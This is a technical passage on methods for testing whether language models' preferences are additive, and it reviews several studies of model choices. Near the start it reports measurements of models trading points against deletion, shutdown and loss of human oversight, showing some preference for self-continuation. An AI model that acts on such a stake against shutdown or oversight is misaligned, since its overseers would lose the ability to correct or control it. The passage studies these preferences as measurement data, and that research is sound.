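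Some of the crossings lie between the levels that the models saw. As the risk of deletion rose, the fitted switching points were 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with perfect separation. Opus 4.1 accepted the points at zero risk and refused them at the next level, while Sonnet 4.5 refused them once the risk reached 50%. Any curve that crosses one half between the same two levels fits such data equally well, so the fitted values don't show that either model is ever indifferent. The tester could continue the search here, because the prompt can include a 45% risk as easily as a 40% one.

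Other fitted crossings fall outside the scale. GPT-5's crossing for shutdown was 12.3, so even at the highest intensity the fitted curve had it taking the points more often than not. Here too, the scale has no intensities on the far side of the point of indifference.

The most gradual change came from Gemini 2.5 Pro when the penalty was a restriction on its capabilities. The proportion choosing 3 changed by 98 percentage points over the scale, and the fitted crossing was at 5.15. One would expect this pattern if a match exists, although the prompt confusingly defined the ends of that scale as "no shutdown time" and the longest shutdown imaginable.

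Mikaelson and colleagues classed 22 of the 48 combinations as unstable. This is weak evidence of erratic preferences, because a single reversal among the eleven proportions makes a curve non-monotone. With 50 answers per level, the standard error near one half is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a reversal. Both studies always attached the penalty to the same number, so a bias towards that number could shift the switching points. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals and choices of 1 together with choices of 2. A 50% rate in their study therefore need not mean indifference between the 3 points and the 2 points.

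### A rate of one half without indifference

Even with two options and balanced order, a system can choose each option half the time for reasons unrelated to their value. The following table shows how often three systems choose the eight-hour flight over the $280, nine-hour target.

| System | At $330, listed first | At $330, listed second | At $230, listed first | At $230, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
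| Flight agent, no position bias | 50% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Flight agent, strong bias towards A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three average 50% at $330. Looking at the two orders separately reveals position bias, and changing the fare reveals random answering. Before accepting a match, the tester should check that the rate is near one half in each order and that raising and lowering the fare move it in opposite directions.

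If the bias is moderate, the tester can run a separate search for each order of the options. With a bias of 2 units of log-odds towards the first option, the flight agent's rate crosses one half at $430 when the eight-hour flight comes first and at $230 when it comes second. Averaging the two fares gives the true match, $330, because the agent's utility is linear in price. If utility were curved in price, correcting the log-odds would be safer than averaging the fares.

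### Preferences that reverse along the attribute

Bisection assumes that making the attribute worse always makes the option less attractive. Suppose a system avoids very cheap tickets and rejects the eight-hour flight at $150, chooses it at $300 and rejects it again at $600. A tester who starts from $150 and $600 sees the system reject the flight at both prices and may conclude that no price makes it as attractive as the target, although two do. GPT-5.4 Nano's preference for the second-cheapest tenth of hotel rooms over the cheapest suggests that this can happen with real prices.

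Reversals alone don't violate restricted solvability. If the rate rises and falls continuously, it still crosses one half somewhere between any two levels whose rates are on opposite sides of one half. But it may cross more than once, and the crossing the search finds depends on where the search starts. Testing a coarse grid of fares first, say every $50 from $200 to $600, would reveal the larger reversals. The tester can then search each interval in which the majority choice changes.

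Reversals appear to be common when the levels are verbal descriptions. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used outcomes from *Utility Engineering* to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order, which gave curves showing how often they chose each version. On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these curves never fell as the version improved. When the models compared versions from the same ladder directly, 97.3% of their answers agreed with the intended order.

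*Incoherent Values?*, a presentation of the study by the authors' research lab, MINT, includes a ladder of ten-minute periods of human happiness at increasing intensity. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose "happy" over saving an alligator from death less often than it chose "mild, low-key" happiness. It also chose the most intense happiness less often than the level below. If the choice rate crosses one half in either drop, a search for indifference along this ladder could stop at more than one place.

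The monotonicity score has several weaknesses as a guide to whether a search would work:

- It treats a drop from 90% to 80% as a failure, but the majority choice stays the same, so this creates neither a preference cycle nor an extra match.
- A flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average curves were also notably flat. A rate that stays near 100% or 0% never falls and never reaches indifference either.
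- Small errors count in full. If two neighbouring versions both had a true rate of one half, 20 independent answers for each would show a drop 44% of the time.

The last of these matters less here, because the trials used temperature zero and most rates were close to 0 or 1. But temperature zero also means that the 20 trials were not independent measurements and that extreme rates don't show strong preferences. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a base model whose rates Ajayi and colleagues calculated from its log-probabilities. Such rates are unlikely to tie exactly, so even a tiny dip would count. A rising or falling curve fitted this model's rates better than most other models' rates, with an average R² of 0.964.

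Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2% and also helped the two larger GPT-5.4 models. It is uncertain whether reversals are as common for prices, because Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that varied only in quantity, such as dollar amounts. They also acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring versions. This kind of ladder is therefore a poor choice for bisection unless a direct test shows that the levels are distinct and the rates move in one direction.

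### Checking that indifference points agree

A single search can produce a precise-looking match that the system's other choices contradict. The simplest check is to reverse the search. If the eight-hour flight at $330 matches the nine-hour one at $280, holding the eight-hour fare at $330 and varying the nine-hour fare should lead back to $280.

Adding a third duration makes the check stronger. The flight agent is indifferent between a seven-hour flight at $380 and the original target. If indifference is transitive, the agent should also be indifferent between that seven-hour flight and the eight-hour flight at $330, so a separate search for a matching seven-hour fare, with the eight-hour flight as the target, should return $380. This check doesn't assume that the preferences are additive.

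The two routes to the seven-hour fare won't agree exactly. If each search has an independent error of up to $10 at 95% confidence, sampling error alone can make the routes differ by about $17. A much larger difference means that at least one match is wrong, that the system's answers depend on which comparison produced them, or that its indifference isn't transitive. Such a difference doesn't show that restricted solvability fails.

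Changes in wording can also cause disagreements. When Mikaelson and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was playing the final round, its fitted switching point for human oversight moved from 7.34 to 3.82. They used only 10 answers per level in that condition, so the size of the shift is uncertain. If two searches differ in both wording and target, either difference could explain a disagreement between them.

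## Testing independence and cancellation on a finite set of choices

Searching for an indifference point requires the tester to be able to offer intermediate levels, but a questionnaire usually has a fixed list of options, perhaps sixteen flights. A finite number of choices determines whether separate utilities exist for that list. Any violation of independence or cancellation among those choices rules out additivity.

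### Changing a shared level

To test independence, the tester asks the agent to choose between two flights with the same level of one attribute, changes that attribute to the same new level in both, and asks again. The earlier agent pays up to $50 to save an hour on a non-refundable ticket but only $20 on a refundable one. Offered an eight-hour flight and a nine-hour flight that costs $35 less, it takes the shorter flight when neither ticket is refundable and the cheaper flight when both are, which violates independence.

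With a price difference of $10 or $60, the agent would have made the same choice both times and passed the test. The tester should therefore find the indifference point at each of the two refund levels. Here those points are $50 and $20, and the agent's choice reverses at any price difference between them.

Pairs in which one flight is both cheaper and shorter can't reveal this change in the exchange rate, because the agent always prefers that flight. In an experiment described in *A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956), only 36 of 120 pairs involved a trade-off. Subjects played employers choosing between 16 candidates, one for each combination of four levels of intelligence and four levels of ability to handle people. In 48 pairs the candidates had the same rating on one attribute, and in another 36 one candidate was better on both. If the experimenters had added a third attribute,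 they could have repeated each of the 36 trade-offs at every level of it.

An additive system may choose at a different rate after the change. If it takes the shorter flight 90% of the time with non-refundable tickets and 60% with refundable ones, its majority choice is the same and independence holds. To show a violation, the tester has to establish that one rate is above 50% and the other is below 50%.

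Suppose the agent's log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values divided by $50. It then chooses the shorter flight 57% of the time when tickets are non-refundable and 43% when they are refundable. With about 380 answers per pair, each majority has a 90% chance of reaching significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and both have an 81% chance of doing so together.

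### Three questions for a 3 × 3 grid

With only two attributes, a system can pass every test of independence and still violate double cancellation. If the tester knows how the system ranks the levels of each attribute, and the system is never indifferent, the tester can determine whether double cancellation holds on a 3 × 3 grid by asking three questions. The questions below use fares of $200, $300 and $400 and durations of three, five and seven hours.

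| Question | Option 1 | Option 2 | What an additive agent's choice of option 1 implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $200, 5 h | $300, 3 h | The step from $200 to $300 outweighs the step from 3 to 5 hours |
| Q2 | $300, 7 h | $400, 5 h | The step from $300 to $400 outweighs the step from 5 to 7 hours |
| Q3 | $200, 7 h | $400, 3 h | The two price steps together outweigh the two duration steps |

An additive agent that picks option 1 in both Q1 and Q2 must also pick it in Q3, and the same goes for option 2. If its answers to Q1 and Q2 differ, either answer to Q3 is consistent with additive utilities. So only two of the eight possible sets of answers violate double cancellation. The non-additive ranking of nine flights in the first section produces one of these, picking option 1 in Q1 and Q2 but option 2 in Q3. Adams and Fagot used the same ranking, with letters in place of fares and hours, to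 show that a weak order and independence don't guarantee additivity. They state that with three levels on each attribute, adding double cancellation to these conditions does guarantee it.

It therefore makes sense to ask Q1 and Q2 first. If the answers differ, the tester can change the middle duration until the answers agree before asking Q3. The price and duration steps should be close in value, because if both price steps far outweigh the duration steps, even an agent with a sizeable interaction will give the expected answer to Q3.

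Fishburn's formula, xy + xʸ, shows how a violation can depend on ties. The earlier grid has comfort scores of 1, 2 and 3 and punctuality scores of 1, 3 and 5. On this grid, the agent violates the Thomsen condition because it is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 3) and between (3, 1) and (1, 5), but not between (3, 3) and (2, 5).

A tester who sets aside the two ties as unresolved will find no violation, because component utilities of 0, 1.1 and 2 for comfort and 0, 1 and 2 for punctuality reproduce every strict preference on the grid. If the tester can offer finer comfort levels, replacing 2 with 1.98 and 3 with 3.02 turns the ties into strict preferences. The agent then prefers (1, 3) to (1.98, 1), at 4 against 3.96, and (3.02, 1) to (1, 5), at 6.04 against 6. Additivity now requires it to prefer (3.02, 3) to (1.98, 5), but it prefers (1.98, 5), at about 40.3 against 36.6. With a noisy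 system, the tester would need a very large number of answers to establish the two narrow preferences.

### Turning the choices into a linear programme

On larger grids, a tester can check all the cancellation conditions at once by setting up a system of inequalities and equations. The unknowns are the component utilities, one for each level of each attribute. Each choice of x over y gives an inequality between the sum of x's component utilities and the sum of y's, and each established tie gives an equation. The preferences are additive on the list if and only if the system has a solution.

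Adams and Fagot gave a procedure for deciding this by eliminating one unknown at a time. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the utilities of $200, $300 and $400, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ those of three, five and seven hours. The ranking of nine flights includes the choices

p₁ + d₂ > p₂ + d₁,
p₂ + d₃ > p₃ + d₂,
p₃ + d₁ > p₁ + d₃.

The first two lines put p₂ between two bounds:

p₁ + d₂ − d₁ > p₂ > p₃ + d₂ − d₃.

A suitable p₂ exists only if the upper bound exceeds the lower one, that is, if p₁ + d₃ > p₃ + d₁. This inequality contradicts the remaining line. Continuing the procedure to the end would leave only 0 > 0. If no such contradiction arises, the tester can work backwards, giving each unknown a value between its bounds, to get an additive utility function.

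The number of inequalities often grows as the unknowns disappear, so a linear programme is more practical. Mallows and Vanderbei used one to find out which rankings are additive. Its general form is

maximise ε subject to Σ v_i(x_i) − Σ v_i(y_i) ≥ ε for every choice of x over y, with every v_i between 0 and 1.

The bounds on v_i stop the solver from raising ε without limit by scaling up all the utilities. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is an additive representation of the choices, and if it is zero, no such representation exists.

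When no representation exists, the solver can also supply a proof. By a standard result on linear inequalities, the inequalities can then be multiplied by non-negative weights, with a positive weight on at least one strict choice, so that they add up to 0 > 0. The weights can be whole numbers because every coefficient in the inequalities is a whole number. Listing each choice as many times as its weight gives a list in which every level appears equally often on the preferred and dispreferred sides.

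General cancellation forbids such lists, so on a finite set it is necessary and sufficient for a weak order to be additive. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* credits this theorem to Dana Scott and Amos Tversky, who published separately in 1964. Adams and Fagot had already stated general cancellation in an appendix, but they reported, from private communications, that it was not sufficient, which the 1964 theorem disproves. They correctly reported that no list of conditions of fixed length is enough for finite grids of every size, a result they credit to Scott and Patrick Suppes.

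A proof of non-additivity can be short. If any list of choices cancels, then some cancelling list has at most one more distinct choice than there are free component values. With five attributes of four levels each, 15 values are free, so 16 distinct choices are always enough, though some may need to be repeated. For two attributes, Araujo and colleagues conjecture that every non-additive strict ranking has a cancelling list in which no outcome appears twice.

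### Violations that simpler tests miss

A ranking can pass double cancellation on every 3 × 3 part of a grid and still not be additive. The following ranking, with 1 as the most preferred, contains a pattern that Mallows and Vanderbei identified.

| | 3 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| $300 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| $400 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Leaving out any one duration gives a 3 × 3 ranking that fits a sum. But four choices in the full ranking cancel:

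- ($200, 5 h) over ($300, 3 h);
- ($400, 3 h) over ($300, 5 h);
- ($300, 9 h) over ($400, 7 h);
- ($300, 7 h) over ($200, 9 h).

If the agent were additive, these choices would rank the steps in a circle. The fare increase from $200 to $300 would outweigh the increase from three to five hours, which would outweigh the fare increase from $300 to $400. That would outweigh the increase from seven to nine hours, which would outweigh the fare increase from $200 to $300. Adams and Fagot derived the condition that rules this out and interpreted it as transitivity for comparisons of utility differences. All four choices are between adjacent flights in the ranking of flights, so they are probably the hardest to establish when answers are noisy.

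Attributes with two levels raise a similar problem once there are five of them. Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour showed in 2005 that independence guarantees additivity for up to four such attributes but not for five. Their counterexample, reproduced in *Notes on Separability of Preferences*, consists of four choices. Here the attributes are extras that a ticket may include.

| Chosen ticket includes | Rejected ticket includes |
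|---|---|
| bag, seat choice, meal | refund, lounge |
| refund, meal | bag, seat choice |
| seat choice, lounge | bag, meal |
| bag | seat choice, meal |

The refund and the lounge each appear once in each column, and the bag, the seat choice and the meal each appear twice. Each column lists four tickets, so the number of tickets without each extra is also equal. Everything cancels, so no set of values for the five extras can produce these choices.

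An agent that makes the choices in the table and still satisfies independence is easy to construct. Let the refund be worth $100, the bag $60, the seat choice $50, the lounge $20 and the meal $10. The two tickets in each row of the table then have the same total value. The agent ranks all 32 tickets by total value and breaks these four ties as the table shows, whatever other extras the two tickets share. No other ties arise, and no three tickets have the same total, so its preferences form a weak order. They satisfy independence because each comparison depends only on the extras that differ. But the agent departs from additivity only when two tickets have the same total value, so a test with noisy answers could easily miss the departure.

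### How much a pass is worth

Passing on a 3 × 3 grid is weak evidence of additivity, because a system that answers the three questions by tossing a coin would pass 75% of the time. Mallows and Vanderbei counted the strict rankings that respect the order of levels on both attributes, and their counts show how many violations the 3 × 3 tests would miss on larger grids.

| Grid | Rankings that respect both orders | Non-additive | Non-additive but additive on every 3 × 3 part |
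|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 6 (14%) | 0 |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 167 (36%) | 8 |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 3,423 (57%) | 190 |
| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 17,364 (72%) | 932 |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 63,936 (73%) | 3,152 |

Testing every 3 × 3 part of a 4 × 4 grid would therefore find about 95% of the non-additive rankings, while the linear programme would find all of them from the same choices.

Independence can be a much more demanding test than double cancellation. Hodge, in *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections*, describes preferences without interdependencies between issues as rare and sensitive to small changes. With three yes-or-no issues, there are 40,320 strict rankings of the eight outcomes. A ranking that satisfies independence is determined by which answer is better on each issue (8 possibilities), the issues' order of importance (6) and whether the most important issue outweighs the other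 two together (2). Only 96 rankings, or about 0.24%, therefore satisfy independence, and all of them are additive.

Since an AI system's preferences are not drawn at random, it is more useful to ask whether tests on the chosen grid would detect a particular kind of interaction. The agent that scores flights by x + y + min{x, y} has non-additive preferences when comfort and punctuality can take any value. Suppose the tester offers only the levels 0, 1 and 2 on both attributes. Assigning these levels utilities of 0, 1 and 1.9 on each attribute and adding them reproduces the agent's whole ranking, including ties, so the agent passes every possible test of additivity on this grid.

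With comfort levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and punctuality levels of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the same agent violates the Thomsen condition, as calculated earlier. This grid also has only nine flights, but its levels produce ties that the additive model can't reproduce. Before testing a real system, a tester can simulate agents with plausible interactions between attributes and choose levels that reveal those interactions.

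### Distinguishing violations from noise

With noisy answers, even an additive system will sometimes appear to violate cancellation. If the system is indifferent between the options in all three questions on the 3 × 3 grid, its majority answers will violate cancellation about 25% of the time. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce this rate, because the majorities are still random. The tester also needs to check how strongly the answers support each majority.

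Suppose the tester asks each of three questions 100 times, and the answers that would together violate double cancellation come up 65, 63 and 54 times. The first two majorities are clear, but a fair coin would give at least 54 heads in 100 tosses about 24% of the time. The violation depends on all three majorities being right, so pooling the counts into 182 out of 300 would make it look far more certain than it is.

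An order-constrained likelihood test makes this exact by letting each question have its own choice rate and requiring only that the majority choices fit an additive ranking. The best fit leaves the first two rates at 65% and 63% and moves the third from 54% to just under 50%. The observed answers are only about 1.4 times less probable under this fit than under the observed rates, so the evidence against additivity is weak.

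A simple rule for a list chosen in advance is to report a violation only if every majority in it is significant at the 5% level. If the system is additive, at least one of those majorities must be false, so the rule wrongly reports a violation at most 5% of the time. If the true rates are all 60%, the rule needs about 290 answers per question to have a 90% chance of finding all three majorities significant.

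A Bayesian test uses the same constraint but reports the probability that the choice rates violate it. If every combination of choice rates is equally likely beforehand, this probability starts at 25%, and the counts of 65, 63 and 54 raise it to about 78%. If the tester instead starts from one in seven, the share of non-additive rankings on the grid, the result is about 64%. The tester should therefore report the starting probability. On a larger grid, the tester can draw many sets of choice rates from the posterior distribution, run the linear programme on the majorities in each and report how often no solution exists.

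Slack variables offer a quicker summary. The tester replaces each strict inequality with

Σ v_i(x_i) − Σ v_i(y_i) ≥ 1 − s, where s ≥ 0,

removes the upper bounds on the utilities, and minimises the total of the slacks s. Choices with more answers or clearer majorities can carry more weight. Additive choices need no slack. For the three choices in the 3 × 3 violation, adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3 − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃), so the total is at least 3. The solver can assign all of it to one choice or spread it over the three, which means that slack does not identify which answer is wrong. The total also has no natural threshold, so the tester should compare it with totals from simulated additive agents that have the same amount of noise.

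Testing many lists raises too many false alarms if the tester allows a 5% error rate on each. A 4 × 4 grid, for example, contains sixteen 3 × 3 parts, and dividing the 5% by 16 corrects for testing them all. The linear programme searches every possible list, so no such simple division is available. Because an AI system will answer the same question again in a new conversation, the tester can instead use one set of answers to find a cancelling list, then ask only those questions again and apply the 5% rule to the new answers.

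Even a well-established violation may come from a mixture of additive rankings. Imagine a system that follows one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

| Ranking | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 1 |
| II | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| III | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Majority | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

Each ranking can be represented as a sum of separate utilities, but the majority answers, each given two-thirds of the time, violate double cancellation. If the rankings correspond to different wordings of the question, analysing each wording separately will remove the violation.

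Adams and Fagot had no statistical model for such errors. They suggested revising the theory if deviations from it are regular, whereas irregular deviations may reflect lapses of attention or a limited ability to tell close options apart. They saw no rigid criterion for deciding between these explanations.

### Predicting new choices

A tester can also check additivity's predictions against choices held back from the analysis. Adams and Fagot recommend against predicting from a single computed set of utilities, since other utilities may fit the same choices. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with five rods measured by comparing some of them end to end. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the comparisons, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. Under the first set of lengths, the second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together, but under the second set they are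 longer, by 33 to 32.

Adams and Fagot treat the difference between the two sums as another unknown. The tester uses a linear programme to find the largest and smallest values this difference can take, given the observed choices. Additivity predicts the choice if the difference is positive in every solution, but gives no prediction to test if the difference can have either sign. For the employers in their experiment, between six and eight choices were enough to imply the rest of the 120, whereas transitivity alone would have required at least 15.

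High accuracy on held-out choices can be misleading because many choices are easy. In the employer experiment, any model that prefers higher ratings gets 84 of the 120 pairs right if the employer does too. The other 36 pairs, which involve trade-offs, are a better test, especially the close ones. Noise also limits accuracy. If a system gives its majority answer 80% of the time, no prediction can match more than 80% of its individual answers on average. A tester should therefore compare the additive model with this limit and with a model that allows interactions, using the same held-out choices.

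### Checking the test on known systems

A tester can measure the error rates of the whole procedure by running it on simulated agents whose preferences are known. An additive agent with realistic noise and position bias shows how often the procedure reports a false violation, and a second agent with an interaction added shows how often it misses a real one.

Simulations leave out the quirks of language models, such as uneven responses to round prices. To account for these, the tester also needs to try the procedure on two trained language models, one with a known additive utility and one with a known interaction. The first could learn to value a refund at $80 on every flight, and the second to value it at $80 on short flights and $200 on long ones. If both models pass the test, then a pass from an ordinary model is no evidence that its preferences are additive.

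### Evaluations based on representation theorems

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to evaluate language models with theorems that state exactly when behaviour fits some objective. Such an evaluation needs no correct answers or human ratings, since it only compares a model's responses with one another. The paper contains no experiments, but it describes three tests:

- For probabilities, a linear programme finds the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's stated probabilities.
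- For purchases, the tester varies prices and budgets and measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the model's choices fit some utility function.
- For investments under uncertainty, a similar index measures how far the model's portfolios depart from maximising expected utility.

None of these tests concerns attributes such as price and duration, but the test for investments is closely related to additivity. Expected utility adds up a term for each state of the world, and Bouyssou and Pirlot list it as a special case of the additive model. The condition Andrews uses, from a 2015 paper by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, resembles cancellation. It applies to lists of payoff comparisons in which each state and each observation appears equally often on both sides. It is stricter than additivity because the utility of money must have the same shape in every state.

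General cancellation would fit into this programme. Andrews argues that when a condition is both necessary and sufficient, a model that satisfies it has passed every possible test of the same data. The linear programme tests such a condition, but a model that passes double cancellation on every 3 × 3 part of a grid may still fail a longer test. Neither result covers options that the tester never offered.

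Andrews also wants each test to give a continuous penalty that developers could use in training. The largest ε from the linear programme can't be this penalty, because it is zero for every set of non-additive choices. The smallest total slack distinguishes mild violations from serious ones, but it can jump when a single choice reverses. Andrews avoids most of these jumps by asking models for probabilities or amounts of money instead of choices between two options.

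He advises assigning the model one role for each batch of questions, since different roles may reasonably have different preferences. He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting any resulting inconsistency as a violation. That makes sense if the aim is to train a model to be consistent, but a test of additivity should analyse each wording separately.

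## Studies of whether language models' preferences add up

A literature search in 2026 found no published study that tests an AI system for restricted solvability or double cancellation by name, though it could have missed tests that go by other names. Several studies come close, because they add up fitted scores, fit additive formulas to choices, or compare dollar amounts that should add up. Some of them would become tests of additivity with only a few more questions or another analysis of the same answers.

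### Adding the ratings of tasks

A sequence of two tasks is an outcome with two attributes, the first task and the second. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between single tasks and then between two-task sequences. The twelve tasks ranged from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus, and one was to do nothing. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to both sets of choices and compared each sequence's rating with the sum of its two tasks' ratings. The sequence ratings and the sums were clearly correlated, but far from perfectly.

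A high correlation doesn't show that preferences are additive. The ranking of nine flights that violates double cancellation is an example. If the flights are scored from 9 for the best to 1 for the worst, the best-fitting sums of a price term and a duration term correlate with these scores at 0.97, although no such sum reproduces the ranking.

A low correlation also doesn't show that preferences aren't additive. Suppose an agent has two attributes, each with four levels worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and always prefers the higher total. If its fitted ratings grow as the exponential of the total, they correlate with the totals at only 0.77. GPT-5 mini's ratings curved in a broadly similar way. A straight-line fit predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for more neutral sequences. Additivity depends only on the order of the sequences, and a curve can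 leave that order unchanged.

Some correlation was almost inevitable because five of the twelve tasks were seriously harmful requests, and any system that avoids such requests will give lower ratings to sequences that contain more of them. But the comparison was also stricter than additivity requires, because it gave each task the same value in both positions, and an additive agent may care more about what it does first.

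A more interesting anomaly is that Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Suppose Haiku would rather write a poem than do nothing, and would rather write a story than do nothing. If a single task amounts to that task followed by nothing, independence requires Haiku to prefer writing the poem and then the story to doing nothing twice, so preferring to do nothing would violate independence.

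However, the anomaly is in fitted ratings from two separate experiments, and a model may interpret "do this task" differently from "do this task, then do nothing". A proper test would offer only sequences and check the majority choice in each comparison. Twelve tasks give 144 sequences, which is also enough for many tests of double cancellation.

### Zero points and combined experiences

Adding the same constant to every task's rating does not change the predicted choices, so choices between single tasks cannot show which tasks are better than nothing unless "nothing" is one of the options. Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) nevertheless reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones for language models. The paper studies "functional wellbeing", meaning that models behave as though some things were good or bad for them, and does not claim that they are conscious.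 According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses such evidence, the researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities and used a technique to locate an absolute zero, which let them treat the scores as positive or negative.

The Center for AI Safety lists scores of +2.30 for positive personal reflection and −1.63 for a user's attempt to jailbreak the model. Legal and compliance tasks score +0.13 and nonsensical input scores −0.04, so a small shift in the zero point would change the sign of either.

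There are at least two ways to fix a zero. One is to include a neutral option, such as having no experience at all, and subtract its score from all the others. This assumes nothing about combinations. The other is to compare experiences with combinations of experiences and assume that their values add. If s is a score on a scale with an unknown zero point z, then

s(a and b) = s(a) + s(b) − z.

Suppose two experiences score 3 and 4 separately and 5 together. If values add, the zero point z is 2, and both experiences are good. But if another two score 5 and 6 separately and 7 together, z is 4, which would make the experience that scored 3 bad. The two estimates of z differ, so values on this scale don't add. Averaging the estimates to get 3 would hide the problem.

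Finding the zero point from combinations assumes that a model's preferences add up, so using that zero point as evidence that they do would be circular. Finding it from a neutral option doesn't require this assumption. The signed scores look the same with either method. The models also tried to end bad experiences when they could, which provides a separate check on the zero point. If it is in the right place, they should start doing this at scores just below it.

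### Dollar amounts that ought to agree

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for amounts of money instead of choices. Each prompt described a user, such as one whose main priority was a low fare. In an item query, the model gave the most this user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In an offer-pair query, the model saw two items with prices and gave the change in the second price that would make the user indifferent between the two offers.

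If the user's value for item x is U(x), Ford and colleagues take the value of buying it at price p to be

U(x) − p.

This formula is additive between the item and money, and a dollar counts the same at every price. The values of an item's features don't have to add up, because each item can have any value. A model that valued an airline more on long flights than on short ones could still fit the formula perfectly.

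The formula implies that different ways of making the same comparison should give the same result, which allows two tests. P1 compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third offer. P2 compares the direct answer with the difference between two item queries, adjusted for the listed prices. Each model answered each of 300 queries 15 times, which gave 96 comparisons for P1 and 48 for P2. For each user description, the researchers also found the item values that best reproduced all the answers, and measured the remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices.

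| Model | Remaining error, flights | Remaining error, hotels | P1 comparisons that disagree | P2 comparisons that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% |

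The last two columns count statistically significant disagreements, so they depend on how much a model's answers vary. Qwen has the fewest disagreements but the largest errors for flights and hotels, probably because its answers were noisier. Some disagreements also reversed the preferred offer. This happened in 2.1% to 12.5% of P2 comparisons, depending on the model, and in at most 4.2% of P1 comparisons.

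An additive agent can fail both tests if its price component is curved, so these results don't show that the models' preferences are not additive. Suppose an agent has a logarithmic price component and will always pay up to 20% more to save an hour. If a nine-hour flight costs $250, it will pay up to $300 for an eight-hour flight and up to $360 for a seven-hour one.

Suppose that all three flights have a listed price of $250. When asked to compare the nine-hour and seven-hour flights directly, the agent answers $110. Comparing each with the eight-hour flight instead gives two answers of $50, which total $100, so the agent fails P1 by $10. Now suppose that the most the agent would pay is $500 for the nine-hour flight, and hence $600 for the eight-hour one. The difference between the item queries is then $100, but the offer-pair query at a listed price of $250 gives $50, so the agent also fails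 P2.

For the same agent, the item answers can even rank the flights in the wrong order. If the eight-hour flight costs $320 and the nine-hour flight costs $250, subtracting these prices from the item answers leaves $280 for the eight-hour flight and $250 for the nine-hour one. But the agent prefers the nine-hour flight, because it would pay at most $300 for the eight-hour one when the nine-hour one costs $250.

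Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out wealth effects and binding budgets. Their hotel prices ran from $100 to $1,000, so a curved price component would matter especially for hotels and may explain part of the large errors. They also warn against comparing the three kinds of item directly, because the sets of queries differed.

A supplementary test divided four gradual changes, in an apartment's size or a flight's duration, into finer and finer steps. Going from two steps to sixteen raised the average P1 error from 5.7% to 17.1% of the price for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. The logarithmic agent's error rose less steeply, from 4.0% to 7.1%. The two models may have given round numbers for very small changes, which would add up to a large error over sixteen steps.

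P2's failures can come from inconsistency between question formats, but P1's can't, because P1 uses only one format. To separate the explanations, an analyst could replace p in the formula with any increasing function of p and fit the formula to each format separately. If both formats fit but require different item values, they are inconsistent with each other. If the answers within one format still don't fit, either the value of an item interacts with its price or the answers are inconsistent in some other way.

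The hotels in this study form a 3 × 3 grid of star ratings and prices, so three comparisons would test double cancellation:

- 2.8 stars at $100 against 5 stars at $550;
- 0.5 stars at $550 against 2.8 stars at $1,000;
- 0.5 stars at $100 against 5 stars at $1,000.

A model answering for a thrifty user would probably choose the cheaper room every time and pass. Price gaps much smaller than $450 would make a better test.

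### Additive formulas fitted to hotel choices

Most research on what language models will pay for has them choose between options and assumes an additive formula from the start. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) described hotel rooms by price and six other attributes, including the view, the floor, club access and the right to cancel. They paired the 480 possible rooms at random to make 240 choices. They then fitted a logit model in which each attribute contributes separately to the log-odds, and divided each attribute's weight by the weight on price to get a willingness to pay.

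The formula fitted some models much better than others. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting a constant and 1 means perfect prediction, it scored 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores don't test additivity. A formula can predict most choices and still miss a systematic interaction in the rest. A poor fit can come from position bias, or from nonlinear effects of price or floor, which additivity allows but the formula does not.

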